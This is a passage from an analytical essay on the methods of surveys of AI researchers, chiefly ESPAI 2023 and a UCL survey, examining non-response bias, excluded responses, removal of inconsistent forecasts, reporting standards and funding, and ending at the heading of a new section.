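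Müller and Bostrom asked recipients of their 2012–13 survey to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI research, still refused, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To measure non-response bias after the survey, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and sent them personal emails pressing them to respond.

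Three of the 28 answered. The two highly cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than was typical of their group, and the person from the philosophy conference expected it later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom say that three answers are too few for a confident judgement, but that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect human-level AI later. The method was itself subject to non-response bias, since 25 people still hadn't answered, and they may have included sceptics like Dreyfus. Getting more answers would probably take a substantial payment or a phone call.

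In 2024 AI Impacts tried a less demanding method, a link where people who didn't want to take the survey could say why. Twelve of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Grace suggests that such objections could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely, and that even then the effect on the results would be small. She is about right about the effect at 10%. If a tenth of the non-respondents to ESPAI 2023 had declined for such reasons and would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%. But two out of twelve is a sixth, and with a sixth the share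 would fall just below half. It is impossible to tell from twelve self-selected replies whether a tenth or a sixth is closer to the true proportion. Grace also points out that the ordinary excuses are hard to interpret, because someone who has no time for the survey might have found some if they were more concerned about the subject.

### Late answers and repeat respondents

Organisers who send reminders can compare the people who answered at once with those who needed several emails. If the late respondents were less worried, the people who never answered might be less worried still, assuming that reluctant respondents resemble non-respondents. The comparison needs no extra data, since survey software records when each response arrives. Both AI Impacts and the UCL team sent reminders, but neither reports this comparison. For ESPAI 2022, the two groups would have been about equally large,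 as roughly half of the responses came after the first email. In 2023, AI Impacts closed the survey nine days after the main invitation, so even the late respondents answered fairly soon.

Going back to earlier respondents is more informative, because the organisers already have answers from them. In 2019 Zhang's team wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI 2016. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 84 replied (24%), and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined forecast of these 49 for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but in such a small group the change could easily be due to chance.

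The team wanted to see whether people had changed their minds, but the data can also be used to examine non-response bias. In 2016, the 49 people who answered again and could be matched had expected high-level machine intelligence by 2062, four years later than the full group of respondents, who had expected it by 2058. Part of the reason may be that only 14% of those who answered again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. These surveys rarely have a record of non-respondents' opinions, and here the bias looks modest. However, the comparison covers only people who had answered once before, and 49 is a small sample. AI Impacts contacted earlier respondents again in 2022, and could make the same comparison for the questions about extinction.

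The return rate of 24% is informative too. Among people whom the team contacted for the first time in 2019, about 20% responded. If a fixed group of enthusiasts filled in every survey while everybody else ignored them, nearly all the earlier respondents should have answered again. If each person has a stable probability $\rho$ of answering, the expected return rate is

$$\frac{\overline{\rho^2}}{\bar\rho}=\bar\rho+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\rho)}{\bar\rho}$$

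If $\rho$ averages 20% and the return rate is 24%, the standard deviation of $\rho$ is about nine percentage points. On a question that splits researchers evenly, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.3 between opinion and the probability of answering would then bias the result by about seven points. This calculation is rough, and the probabilities could vary more, because some of the 2016 addresses had surely stopped working by 2019 and some people may have felt that one survey was enough. But the low return rate suggests that whether researchers answer depends a good deal on how busy they are that week. A bias of seven points would be nearly enough to bring the ESPAI 2023 median below 5%.

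### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts also argues, without relying on information about non-respondents, that worried researchers didn't produce the 5% median. The survey asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning they had at most discussed the subject a few times, gave a median answer of 5% to the questions about extinction, the same as for all respondents.

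The reasoning is that people who answer a survey because they are strongly concerned about AI must have thought about the subject. Excluding everyone who reports even a moderate amount of thought should remove nearly all of them, if respondents describe themselves accurately. Since the median stays the same without them, they can't be the cause of it.

This is good evidence against the claim that the AI safety community dominated the survey. A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about these social impacts. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so did 53% of the other respondents. The share who had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive also did not rise as the survey became better known. It was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023.

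But people who had thought little about the subject also chose whether to respond, so selection could have affected them too. Suppose that half of all researchers who have hardly thought about the subject would give at least a 5% chance, and that this half is 1.4 times as likely to respond as the other half. Then 58% of the respondents in this group would give at least 5%, which is about what ESPAI 2023 found overall. The subgroup would match the full sample because the same bias affected both.

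Grace responds that people who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to let it determine whether they spend 15 minutes on a survey. This is plausible, especially as the invitation didn't mention risk. If there is a bias in this group, it more likely comes from a trait that affects both whether people take the survey and how they answer it. For instance, people who enjoy speculating about the future may be more willing to open such a survey and to give a nonzero probability to an outcome that others would put at zero.

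Committed sceptics such as Dietterich and Dreyfus had thought about AI for decades, so their absence can't distort the median of the low-thought group, but they would count in a median for the whole field. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or those who thought about it and weren't convinced may have stopped answering surveys about it.

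Publishing the share of the low-thought group who gave 5% or more, as well as the median, would also make the argument easier to judge. Many people give exactly 5%, so that share can change by several points without moving the median. The current argument makes a large bias from worried enthusiasts very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the modest bias that would be enough to lower the median.

### What the other teams report

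O'Donovan and colleagues have now reported that the UCL team sent two reminders, which is an ordinary way to reduce non-response bias. Grace's criticism that the team did nothing visible to reduce this bias is therefore no longer quite fair.

The other criticism, that the paper didn't measure non-response bias, still stands. The paper doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents or weight the responses. It does acknowledge that "we can assume some self-selection bias in the survey", and adds that people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers. But it doesn't estimate the size or direction of the bias, or adjust its conclusions about what AI researchers think to account for it.

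Because they were comparing researchers around the world with the British public, they did check whether UK-based researchers differed from the rest on any major issue, and found no substantial divergences. If a British university's name drew too many British respondents, this probably had little effect on the results. The check does not address the apparent underrepresentation of researchers in China.

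The UCL team could do more to measure non-response bias without another survey. It built its list from arXiv papers, so it should know each invited author's research category, number of papers and most recent submission. If it can still link responses to invitations, it could quickly compare the 5,318 people who finished with the other 94,000 on these characteristics, without looking up CVs.

Pew did not compare respondents with non-respondents either, but it limits its claims accordingly. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, senior researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether its experts represent all AI experts. Pew did try to reach groups that are scarce in the field, for example by including the meetings of affinity groups such as Black in AI and Latinx in AI. It also gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the expert survey. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's answer, because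 a margin of error assumes a random sample and Pew invited everyone whose address it had found.

There is little information on how the two remaining surveys handled non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues call the survey by Bao and colleagues "more robust" than ESPAI 2023, but the features they describe are its method of grouping respondents by attitude and its comparison with the public, neither of which protects against non-response bias. For the AAAI panel's survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report how many members answered and what they thought, but mention no check on how those 475 differed from the rest of the association.

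## Which responses are left out of the analysis

Some of the answers that people give in a survey never reach the published results. Grace complained about one such case, the fifth of completed surveys that the UCL team apparently excluded. Some readers of ESPAI have made a similar complaint, that only a handful of people answered its questions about extinction. Whether a missing answer matters depends on why it is missing, and there are four possible reasons:

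- The respondent abandoned the questionnaire partway through.
- The respondent saw the question and skipped it.
- The software never showed the question, because it had randomly assigned the respondent to a different one.
- The researchers removed the answer, or the whole questionnaire, after receiving it.

Abandoned, skipped and unseen questions all appear as identical empty cells in a data file, and a removed response may not appear at all. Respondents decide whether to abandon a survey or skip a question, so their opinions may influence which answers are missing. When a question is randomly assigned, the respondents who see it are representative of those who don't. When researchers remove responses, the risk of bias depends on the rule they use.

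| What is missing | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned questionnaires | 128 of 2,778 (5%) | 2,277 of 7,595 (30%) |
| Skipped questions | On average, 4% of those shown a standard question | 13% for greatest worry, 12% for country of work |
| Unseen questions | 50% to 95% of respondents, for most questions | None described |
| Removed responses | About 8% of the forecasts, but no whole questionnaires | 1,058 of 5,318 completed questionnaires (20%) |

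### Skipped questions and unseen questions

ESPAI 2023 kept everyone who answered at least one question, and it lost few answers to people leaving early or skipping questions. According to Grace and colleagues, even the most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90.3% of those who saw it. Respondents couldn't skip the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence.

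Random allocation makes it look as though respondents skipped far more questions than they did. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts showed most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. For example, each person forecast only four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 forecasts. A reader who didn't know about the allocation could easily conclude that 90% of respondents had refused to answer.

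AI Impacts thinks that some readers underestimated how many people answered its question about extinction. The three versions of the question got 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, for a total of 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. A reader who noticed only the 655 people asked about the next 100 years would think that less than a quarter of respondents had answered.

The complaint is stronger against ESPAI 2022, in which 149 people answered one version and 162 answered the other. These 311 people were 42% of the 738 respondents, although 559 answered the related question about long-run outcomes. Samples of about 150 have a margin of error of around eight percentage points, compared with less than three for the 1,321 people in 2023. Random allocation also produces a sample that represents only the people still taking the survey when it happens. More than a quarter of the 2022 respondents didn't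 finish, and the direct question about extinction comes at the end.

For 2023, counting skipped questions barely changes the worst case for people who left early. 95% of all respondents answered one of the three versions, so leaving and skipping together removed only about 5%. The true median therefore can't be below about the 47th percentile of the answers received, where the answer is still a 5% chance.

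Skipped questions matter more in the UCL survey, where a "completed" questionnaire could still contain blanks. In the data that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, 542 of the 4,260 respondents left the box for their greatest worry about AI empty. Among those who wrote something, 1.4% said that nothing worried them. That figure is likely to be too low, because a free-text question about worries is easiest to skip for people who have none. If everyone who left the box empty had no worries, the figure would be 14%, and "nothing" would be the most common answer, ahead of malicious use, but most of them probably just didn't want to type.

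A percentage can also depend on whether blank answers are counted in the denominator. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 714 respondents, or 17%, worked in low- and middle-income countries. This is 17% of everyone in the dataset, including the 495 people who didn't name a country. Among those who named one, the share was 19%.

### When researchers should remove a response

Survey teams often have good reasons for removing responses. Research ethics rules forbid them to use answers from people who didn't consent. Answers from people outside the target population who obtained a link don't belong in the results, and if someone answered twice, one set has to be removed. Many teams also include an attention check, such as an item telling people to choose "strongly disagree", and remove those who choose something else because they probably weren't reading.

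It is safer to choose the exclusion rules before seeing the data. Otherwise researchers can try several and keep the one that gives the result they like, perhaps without realising it. Suppose that 1,000 people split evenly on a question, and the researchers consider ten rules, each of which would remove a different fifth of the responses for reasons unrelated to opinion. Each rule shifts the result a little by chance, and the most favourable of the ten shifts it by about 1.2 percentage points on average. This could turn an even split into a narrow majority, but not a large one.

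Grace and colleagues preregistered ESPAI 2023 and its analysis, meaning they publicly filed a plan in advance. This guards against choosing exclusion rules after seeing the responses, to the extent that the plan covers those rules.

A rule linked to people's opinions can distort the results more, even if the researchers choose it in advance. For example, a team might remove everyone who puts the chance of extinction at exactly 0%, on the grounds that nobody can be certain. If 58% of all respondents give at least a 5% chance and 10% give zero, the rule raises the 58% to 64%. Sometimes such a rule is unavoidable. Researchers must remove people who refuse consent, for instance, even if those people are unusually distrustful of institutions that collect data.

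### The 1,058 missing UCL responses

Grace's figure of 20% is correct. The analysis leaves out 1,058 of the 5,318 completed surveys (19.9%) and covers the other 4,260. The summary that the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published with its report in 2025 gave only the 4,260. The 2026 paper gives both totals, but the only reason it states for leaving out a completed survey is a missing "yes" on the consent form. If there was no other rule, all 1,058 people completed the survey without clicking "yes".

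Perhaps the people who refused consent never filled in the questionnaire, since it would be odd for so many to do both. The UCL team used the survey platform Qualtrics, which can send anyone who clicks "no" straight to the closing page and record the survey as finished. The 1,058 are 14% of the 7,595 people who started, similar to the 15% who opened ESPAI 2023 and answered nothing. If so, the team counted refusals as completed surveys and discarded nobody's opinions, and its response rate is 4.3%, as Grace's comparison implied. This seems the most likely explanation that fits the stated rule, though 14% is a lot of people to click "no" when they could have closed the page.

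Alternatively, the form may have let people leave the consent question blank and carry on, leaving the team with up to 1,058 real responses that it wasn't allowed to use. Or the team may have applied an unreported rule, such as removing duplicates or people who answered implausibly fast. O'Donovan and colleagues don't break down the 1,058 by reason. They could resolve this by reporting how many of these people clicked "no" and how many answered any questions.

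Worst-case bounds, which are also used for non-response, show how much removing people who completed the survey could have changed the results. If none of the removed respondents held a view, its share among everyone who completed the survey is 80.1% of the reported figure, and if all of them held it, the share is 19.9 percentage points higher than this minimum. The table applies these bounds to several of the survey's findings. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Tech Brew (2025) splits this into 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw them as roughly equal.

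| Finding | Reported | If no removed respondent agreed | If all of them agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 70% | 90% |
| Use of personal data without consent is a concern | 65% | 52% | 72% |
| Benefits outweigh the risks | 54% | 43% | 63% |
| Artificial general intelligence is inevitable | 51% | 41% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 7% | 27% |

The main finding about benefits and risks holds whatever the removed respondents thought. O'Donovan and colleagues compare their 87% with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Even the lowest possible figure for researchers, 70%, is well above the public's. The share of researchers who think the risks outweigh the benefits could be as high as 27%, almost the same as the public's 28%, but only if every removed respondent thought so.

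The narrow majorities are less secure. Of the respondents who were kept, 54% think the benefits outweigh the risks. This would still be the majority view among everyone who completed the survey if at least 34% of the removed respondents shared it, which is likely given that 54%. But only 51% of those kept think artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most tasks as well as people) is inevitable, and this would no longer be the majority view if fewer than 46% of the removed respondents agreed. A difference of five or six points between the two groups would be enough, and nobody outside the team can rule that out.

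The finding about existential risk is based on fewer answers. About 126 people named it as their greatest worry. If all 1,058 removed respondents had answered the question and named existential risk, the share would rise from 3% to 25%. If they had named it three times as often as the other respondents, the share would be about 5%.

These extremes are very unlikely. If the 1,058 were a random selection, removing them would typically shift a result by about a third of a percentage point. If their views differed from everyone else's by 10 points, the shift would be two points. A larger difference would be least surprising on the concern about personal data, because people who worry about how others use their data may also be less willing to click "yes" on a consent form. In that case, the published 65% could be somewhat too low.

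If the missing people answered but didn't consent, the team can't publish results that include their answers, so outsiders will have only bounds like these.

Abandoned questionnaires could have affected the UCL results more than the removals did, since 2,277 people started but didn't finish, about twice the 1,058 who were removed. Depending on the views of these two groups, the share of everyone who started the survey who think benefits outweigh or balance risks could be anywhere from 49% to 93%. The published results cover 56% of those who started the UCL survey, whereas ESPAI 2023 used at least some answers from 85% of those who opened it.

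### Forecasts that fail a test of logic

AI Impacts also removes responses, but only individual answers, and it keeps the person's other answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed only two answers about extinction, because they were below 0% or above 100%. They removed many more forecasts about when AI will reach various milestones.

| Reason for removing a forecast | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 |
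|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell over time | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100%, and the person had given falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No numerical probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numerical year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Total | 219 of 5,218 (4.2%) | 1,356 of 17,793 (7.6%) |

(The totals assume that no forecast failed two tests. Elsewhere in the paper, Grace and colleagues give slightly different numbers of people for 2023: 196 instead of 206 with falling probabilities, and 7 instead of 67 with answers that added up to 100%.)

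Half of the respondents had to give the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10 years, within 20 years and within 40 or 50 years. The probability can't fall as the period gets longer, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% has probably misunderstood the question and divided 100% among three separate periods. Grace and colleagues therefore removed such answers. They also removed the same person's answers to other questions if those rose but added up to 100%, such as 10%, 30% and 60%.

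Whether this rule removes someone depends partly on when they expect a milestone to be reached. Among people who misread the question and split 100% between the periods, those who expect the milestone soon will put most of it in the first period. Their probabilities fall, so the rule removes them. Those who expect it late will give rising probabilities, so the rule removes them only if they gave falling probabilities elsewhere. The removals should therefore make the forecasts slightly too late.

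These exclusions can't have had a large effect on the published forecast, which gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The two rules about falling probabilities and totals of 100% removed 3.8% of the forecasts. Suppose they removed the same share of the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, and that everyone affected was certain it would arrive by 2047. Putting those forecasts back would raise the 50% to about 52%. The forecast probability rises by about two points a year in the two decades before 2047, so it would reach 50% about a year earlier.

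It is less clear that Grace and colleagues needed to remove incomplete forecasts. A complete forecast consists of three pairs of a year and a probability, to which they fit a curve called a gamma distribution. Two pairs are enough to determine such a curve, so they could have used forecasts that were missing only one pair.

Grace and colleagues were right to keep people who answered "never", because removing them would have left out the most sceptical respondents and made the forecasts too early. In 2022 the team replaced "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. The 2023 replacement greatly raises some means. The mean answer for when there will be a 50% chance of full automation of labour is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Fewer than 1% of respondents answering "never" would be enough to produce that mean. Grace and colleagues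 avoid the problem by averaging people's probabilities for each year instead of their dates.

In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 forecasts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). It doesn't mention removing any further responses, but it shows that an analysis can ignore part of an answer without excluding the response. A gamma distribution can match only two points exactly, so the original method sometimes fitted two of a respondent's three points and disregarded the other. One person put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski judges the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the forecasts. Curves that match all three points still give almost the same overall result, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

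Other decisions in the reanalysis made a much bigger difference than the removed answers, which could account for a shift of about one year. Grace and colleagues report separate forecasts for machines doing all tasks and for machines doing all occupations. Adamczewski combines the two with equal weight and uses the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean. The year with a 50% chance is then 2073, which is 26 years later than the 2047 forecast for tasks alone.

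People who cite the survey can leave out responses too. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the earlier forecast, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. Those six articles therefore leave out the answers of the 774 people who forecast the full automation of labour, although AI Impacts kept those answers.

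### Asking people before removing their answers

A 2026 survey about AI's economic effects handled illogical forecasts differently. It wasn't a survey of AI researchers; its respondents were economists, people working in the AI industry and AI policy, forecasters with strong track records and members of the American public. The organisers asked for forecasts of economic growth and other outcomes under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, as well as an overall forecast. Like AI Impacts, they received some answers that were inconsistent with each other.

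The organisers ran seven checks and emailed everyone whose answers failed at least one. They explained the problem and invited people to revise their forecasts, though this was optional. Anyone who spent substantial time on this could receive another $50. The organisers then removed forecasts only where the overall forecast fell outside the range of the three scenario forecasts. This is a clear error, since the overall forecast should be an average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely each scenario is. They removed only the person's forecasts for the outcome and period in which the error occurred.

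Another check flagged people who expected AI to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of respondents. Such an answer may be a typing mistake, so it is worth checking. The organisers kept these answers because removing them would mean excluding people for disagreeing with the majority.

They also published the results before and after this process. For economic growth, the number of economists fell from 69 to 64 and the number of AI experts from 52 to 47. The economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 under rapid AI progress fell from 3.5% a year to 3.3%, while their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. Among the public, 140 of 401 people dropped out of the growth results, a larger share than the UCL team removed. The public's median forecast for growth under rapid progress in the late 2040s fell from 5% to 4.5%. Some of these changes came from people revising their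 answers, so the removals alone may have had a smaller or larger effect.

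## What the published reports disclose

The UCL survey team has not reported why 1,058 completed surveys are missing from the analysis, how it arrived at 43,325 articles or how many emails bounced. The team may have handled all of this well, but readers can't check it, so they have to allow for the worst case as well as the best. If the team confirmed that those 1,058 people had declined consent and answered no questions, readers would not need worst-case ranges to account for their answers.

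Disclosure is therefore a separate criterion from the quality of the method. A pollster could fully disclose a survey of 50 friends and still learn very little about the field. Disclosure can also make a survey look worse. Grace could complain about the excluded 20% only because she knew how many people had completed the survey. If the team had reported only its 4,260 analysed responses, the survey would have looked cleaner. Readers who penalise surveys for the flaws they disclose, but not for missing information, favour the teams that disclose least.

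### Three reporting standards

AAPOR's code of ethics requires pollsters to publish certain facts with their results, including who paid for the survey, the exact wording of the questions, the sampling frame, how the team recruited and paid participants, the survey dates and any weighting. Pollsters must supply other facts, including the counts needed to calculate a response rate, within 30 days if someone asks. A team can therefore follow the code without publishing a response rate.

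Gunther Eysenbach, a researcher in digital health, wrote the Checklist for Reporting Results of Internet E-Surveys (CHERRIES) in 2004. Its items cover whether anyone with the link could answer, how the team prevented people from answering twice, and whether it removed questionnaires finished suspiciously fast. They also include several rates, where most teams report one. The participation rate is the share of people opening the first page who agreed to take part, and the completion rate is the share of those who agreed who then finished. The UCL team reports how many people started and how many finished, but not how many agreed, a number that would probably explain most of the 1,058.

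The Consensus-Based Checklist for Reporting of Survey Studies (CROSS), from 2021, has 40 items and covers all kinds of surveys, including postal and phone surveys. Its items include how the researchers handled non-response and missing answers, and what role the funder played.

Ten items bear on whether a survey's sample represents AI researchers: the sampling frame, the number of invitations, the number that bounced, the rule for calculating the response rate, the dates, the incentives, the full questionnaire, the exclusions and their reasons, the anonymised data and the funding. Much of what the published reports disclose has little to do with this question.

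### The checklist applied to ESPAI 2023 and the UCL survey

The table covers the first nine items. Funding needs more than a yes or a no.

| Item | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Yes | Partly; the selection of the 43,325 articles is unexplained |
| Invitations sent | Yes | Yes |
| Bounced emails | Yes | No |
| Rule for the response rate | Yes | Partly; it names a formula but no threshold for partial responses |
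| Dates | Yes | Yes |
| Incentives | Yes ($50) | Yes (none) |
| Questionnaire | Main questions in the paper, task descriptions in an appendix | Yes, in a separate document |
| Exclusions with reasons | Yes | Partly; one rule, and no breakdown of the 1,058 |
| Anonymised data | Yes | Not in the first deposit of the 2025 report |

ESPAI 2023 discloses more of these items than the UCL survey, but simply counting them would be misleading because they differ so much in importance. The UCL survey doesn't report how many emails bounced, and accounting for them could change its response rate by about one percentage point. It also doesn't explain why it excluded some responses, and some of its findings could change by several points depending on the reasons.

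A survey's date matters because forecasts can change quickly. Grace and colleagues ran ESPAI 2022 between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and ESPAI 2023 in October 2023, after it. The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Both ESPAI 2023 and the UCL survey are now more than two years old, which readers can't tell from a summary that says only "AI researchers think".

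The exact questionnaire matters because summaries paraphrase the questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a public account by the UCL team, gives the survey's open question as "What worries you most about AI?" In the paper, O'Donovan and colleagues give it as "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The difference is small, but only the second makes clear that people had to pick one worry, which matters when interpreting the finding that 3% named existential risk.

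Publishing the data helps most where a result depends on the researchers' judgement. To reach the 3%, one member of the UCL team sorted a tenth of the free-text answers into 65 categories. The team then revised the scheme to 51 codes and gave each answer up to three of them. It gave 4.0% of the answers a separate code for "alignment and control". Some readers will think that a fear of uncontrollable AI belongs with existential risk. Because some answers may have both codes, these readers can tell from the published percentages only that the two together cover between 4% and 7% of the answers. They would need the answers themselves to calculate the exact share. AI Impacts published its data for 2023, which made Adamczewski's reanalysis possible.

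There are reasonable grounds for withholding data, though. The UCL respondents who named a country came from 92 countries, some of which presumably had only a few respondents. A row giving someone's country, gender, degree and type of employer might identify them to colleagues. The team could remove the country column before publishing, if the consent form allowed it to share answers at all.

Readers can check some results without the data. O'Donovan and colleagues compared how often different groups of respondents mentioned each worry, using five variables such as gender and sector and a significance threshold of 5%. With 51 codes, that makes 255 possible comparisons, of which about 13 would pass the threshold by chance if no groups differed. The team says it ran the tests selectively. Women mentioned bias in AI systems more often than men (8% against 4%), and the published numbers of women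 and men put that gap at about 4.5 standard errors. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain a gap that large, even across 255 comparisons, but differences in who chose to respond could.

ESPAI's disclosure is also incomplete. AI Impacts cites its payment trials in defending its methods but hasn't published figures from them. It also hasn't published the number of people it invited to ESPAI 2024, which is basic information for assessing a survey.

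### Not done, or not reported?

When a methods section doesn't mention a step, readers can't tell whether the team skipped it or did it without reporting it. A statement that the step wasn't taken removes this ambiguity. The UCL team discloses that it offered no incentives, which may have reduced the number of responses. Pew Research Center states that it didn't weight its expert results, and explains why.

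Grace blurs the distinction between what a survey team did and what it reported when criticising the UCL survey over non-response bias. The criticism is carefully worded to cover only what the UCL team reported, but it is included in a list of ways the survey's methodology appeared worse, and the team had in fact sent reminders.

How much should readers infer from silence? Let $d$ be the probability that a team took some step, before anyone looks at its report, and $r$ the probability that it would mention the step if it had. If the report is silent, the probability that the team took the step anyway is

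$$\frac{d(1-r)}{d(1-r)+(1-d)}$$

Nearly everyone who runs an email survey sends reminders, but many forget to mention them. If 90% of teams send reminders ($d$) and 50% of those teams report it ($r$), a team that doesn't mention reminders still has an 82% chance of having sent some. Few teams compare respondents with non-respondents. This takes days of looking up CVs, and a team that had done it would want the credit. With $d$ at 30% and $r$ at 95%, a team that doesn't report a comparison has only a 2% chance of having made one. These probabilities are guesses, but they needn't be accurate to show that Grace had weak grounds for the claim about efforts to reduce the bias and strong grounds for the claim about efforts to measure it.

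Survey software normally records bounced emails automatically, so the UCL team probably has the number and could publish it in a sentence.

### Pew, Bao and colleagues, and the AAAI panel

Pew reports its frame, the number of people it emailed, the payment, the reminders and even the pilot that went badly. Its account of the frame is especially useful because it lets readers see that Pew's "AI experts" are a different population from those in the other surveys, such as the machine learning authors in ESPAI. Pew's experts were authors or presenters at 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024, some on technical research, others on ethics, the business of AI or its uses in health care, finance and government. Pew is vaguer about coverage in its Q&A, where it says only that it found email addresses for "the vast majority" of the people on its list.

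Most readers learn about surveys from secondary sources, which repeat little of what the original reports disclose. O'Donovan and colleagues give the sampling frame, sample size and response rate of the survey by Bao and colleagues. They also give the shares of scientists in five attitude groups, the largest being the 40.9% who see both high risks and high benefits. Readers can check that the five shares add up to 100%, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't say when the survey took place, whether participants were paid or which responses were excluded.

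The UCL team gives less detail about the AAAI panel's survey. It reports that 76% of 475 members thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. It doesn't mention how many members the panel approached or how, so a reader can't tell whether the 475 were most of those asked or a small fraction. The panel's own report may include these details. But the UCL team criticises earlier surveys for "poor survey design or small samples", and then quotes this percentage without the information readers need to judge whether the same criticism applies.

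### What came out later

AI Impacts first reported ESPAI 2022 on a web page, giving the sampling frame, the number of people contacted and the response rate. In October 2025, more than three years after that survey closed, Grace and colleagues published a journal paper that adds how many people finished, how many forecasts the team discarded and why.

Details of the UCL survey also appeared in stages. In March 2025 the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation posted its report on Zenodo, a public repository, with a summary that gives the season of the fieldwork, the number of responses (4,260) and 13 findings. The full report or its later revision presumably gave more detail, since Grace calculated a 4% response rate and a 20% exclusion rate in October 2025, and neither can be derived from the summary. The March 2026 paper describes the categories, dates, reminders and consent rule in a single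 methods section.

The survey had closed in July 2024, so the fieldwork did not change between Grace's criticism and that paper. But the paper weakened two of her four criticisms, about the choice of population and about non-response. To that extent, the two teams were arguing about how the survey was reported, and publishing the methods earlier would have avoided some of the dispute.

Polling organisations publish their methodology on the same day as their results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research institute, and links to the full results and methodology directly under the headline. Academic teams may want to save their analysis for a journal, but the counts of invitations, bounces and completed questionnaires are available as soon as a survey closes, and journalists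 write most of their stories long before the journal paper appears.

### What peer review adds

ESPAI 2023 was a preprint when Scientific American published critics' objections to it, and is now an article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The article names its handling editor, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI. Readers can conclude that people outside the project examined the methods and found them good enough to publish. Reviewers can also demand missing details, which may be one reason journal papers tend to report more than web pages.

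Reviewers work from the manuscript, however, and don't see the mailing list or the software's log of who opened what, so they can't confirm that AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails. They also miss errors in the text. The published article still gives inconsistent counts of the people whose forecasts the team removed. It also calls ESPAI 2023 the largest survey of AI researchers to date, to the authors' knowledge, seven months after the UCL team had announced a larger one. Neither slip affects an important result, but they show that reviewers can't be expected to catch every error.

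Peer review also doesn't resolve the main objection, which is the low response rate. If only 15% of the people invited to take a survey responded, the answers of the other 85% are still missing when the paper appears in a journal.

A panel in the research team's own department gave the UCL survey ethics clearance before it began. Such panels review how researchers treat participants, for example whether they ask for consent, so approval is weak evidence of the sample's quality.

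### Who paid, and why it matters

The Zenodo record for the UCL report lists two grants from UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, one for Responsible AI UK and one for the Digital Good Network. The survey was part of the Public Voices in AI project. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder closely associated with effective altruism and concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Scientific American discussed ESPAI 2023 alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI as an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as "an organisation with a focus on existential risk".

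The UCL paper advises readers to be "sceptical of those assessing technologies if they have political or financial stakes". This sensible advice applies to both teams, because each reported results that suit its funders. AI Impacts found that many researchers take extinction seriously. The UCL team, working within a project on public voices, found that researchers and the public share many worries and concluded that there should be more dialogue between them.

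That doesn't make either result wrong. A funder's interests are most likely to affect which questions a team asks and which answer it puts in the headline. They have much less influence over which of 20,000 recipients open an email, unless the recipients recognise the sender. Funding is therefore a reason to read the questionnaire closely, but it is weak evidence about the sample.

Both teams also published results that their backers might dislike. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, and that the median respondent did not, overall, expect an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does nearly all research). The UCL team, based in a department of science and technology studies, reports that AI researchers don't pay attention to social science research and want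 the public involved only at a late stage.

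## Why question wording needs separate judgement

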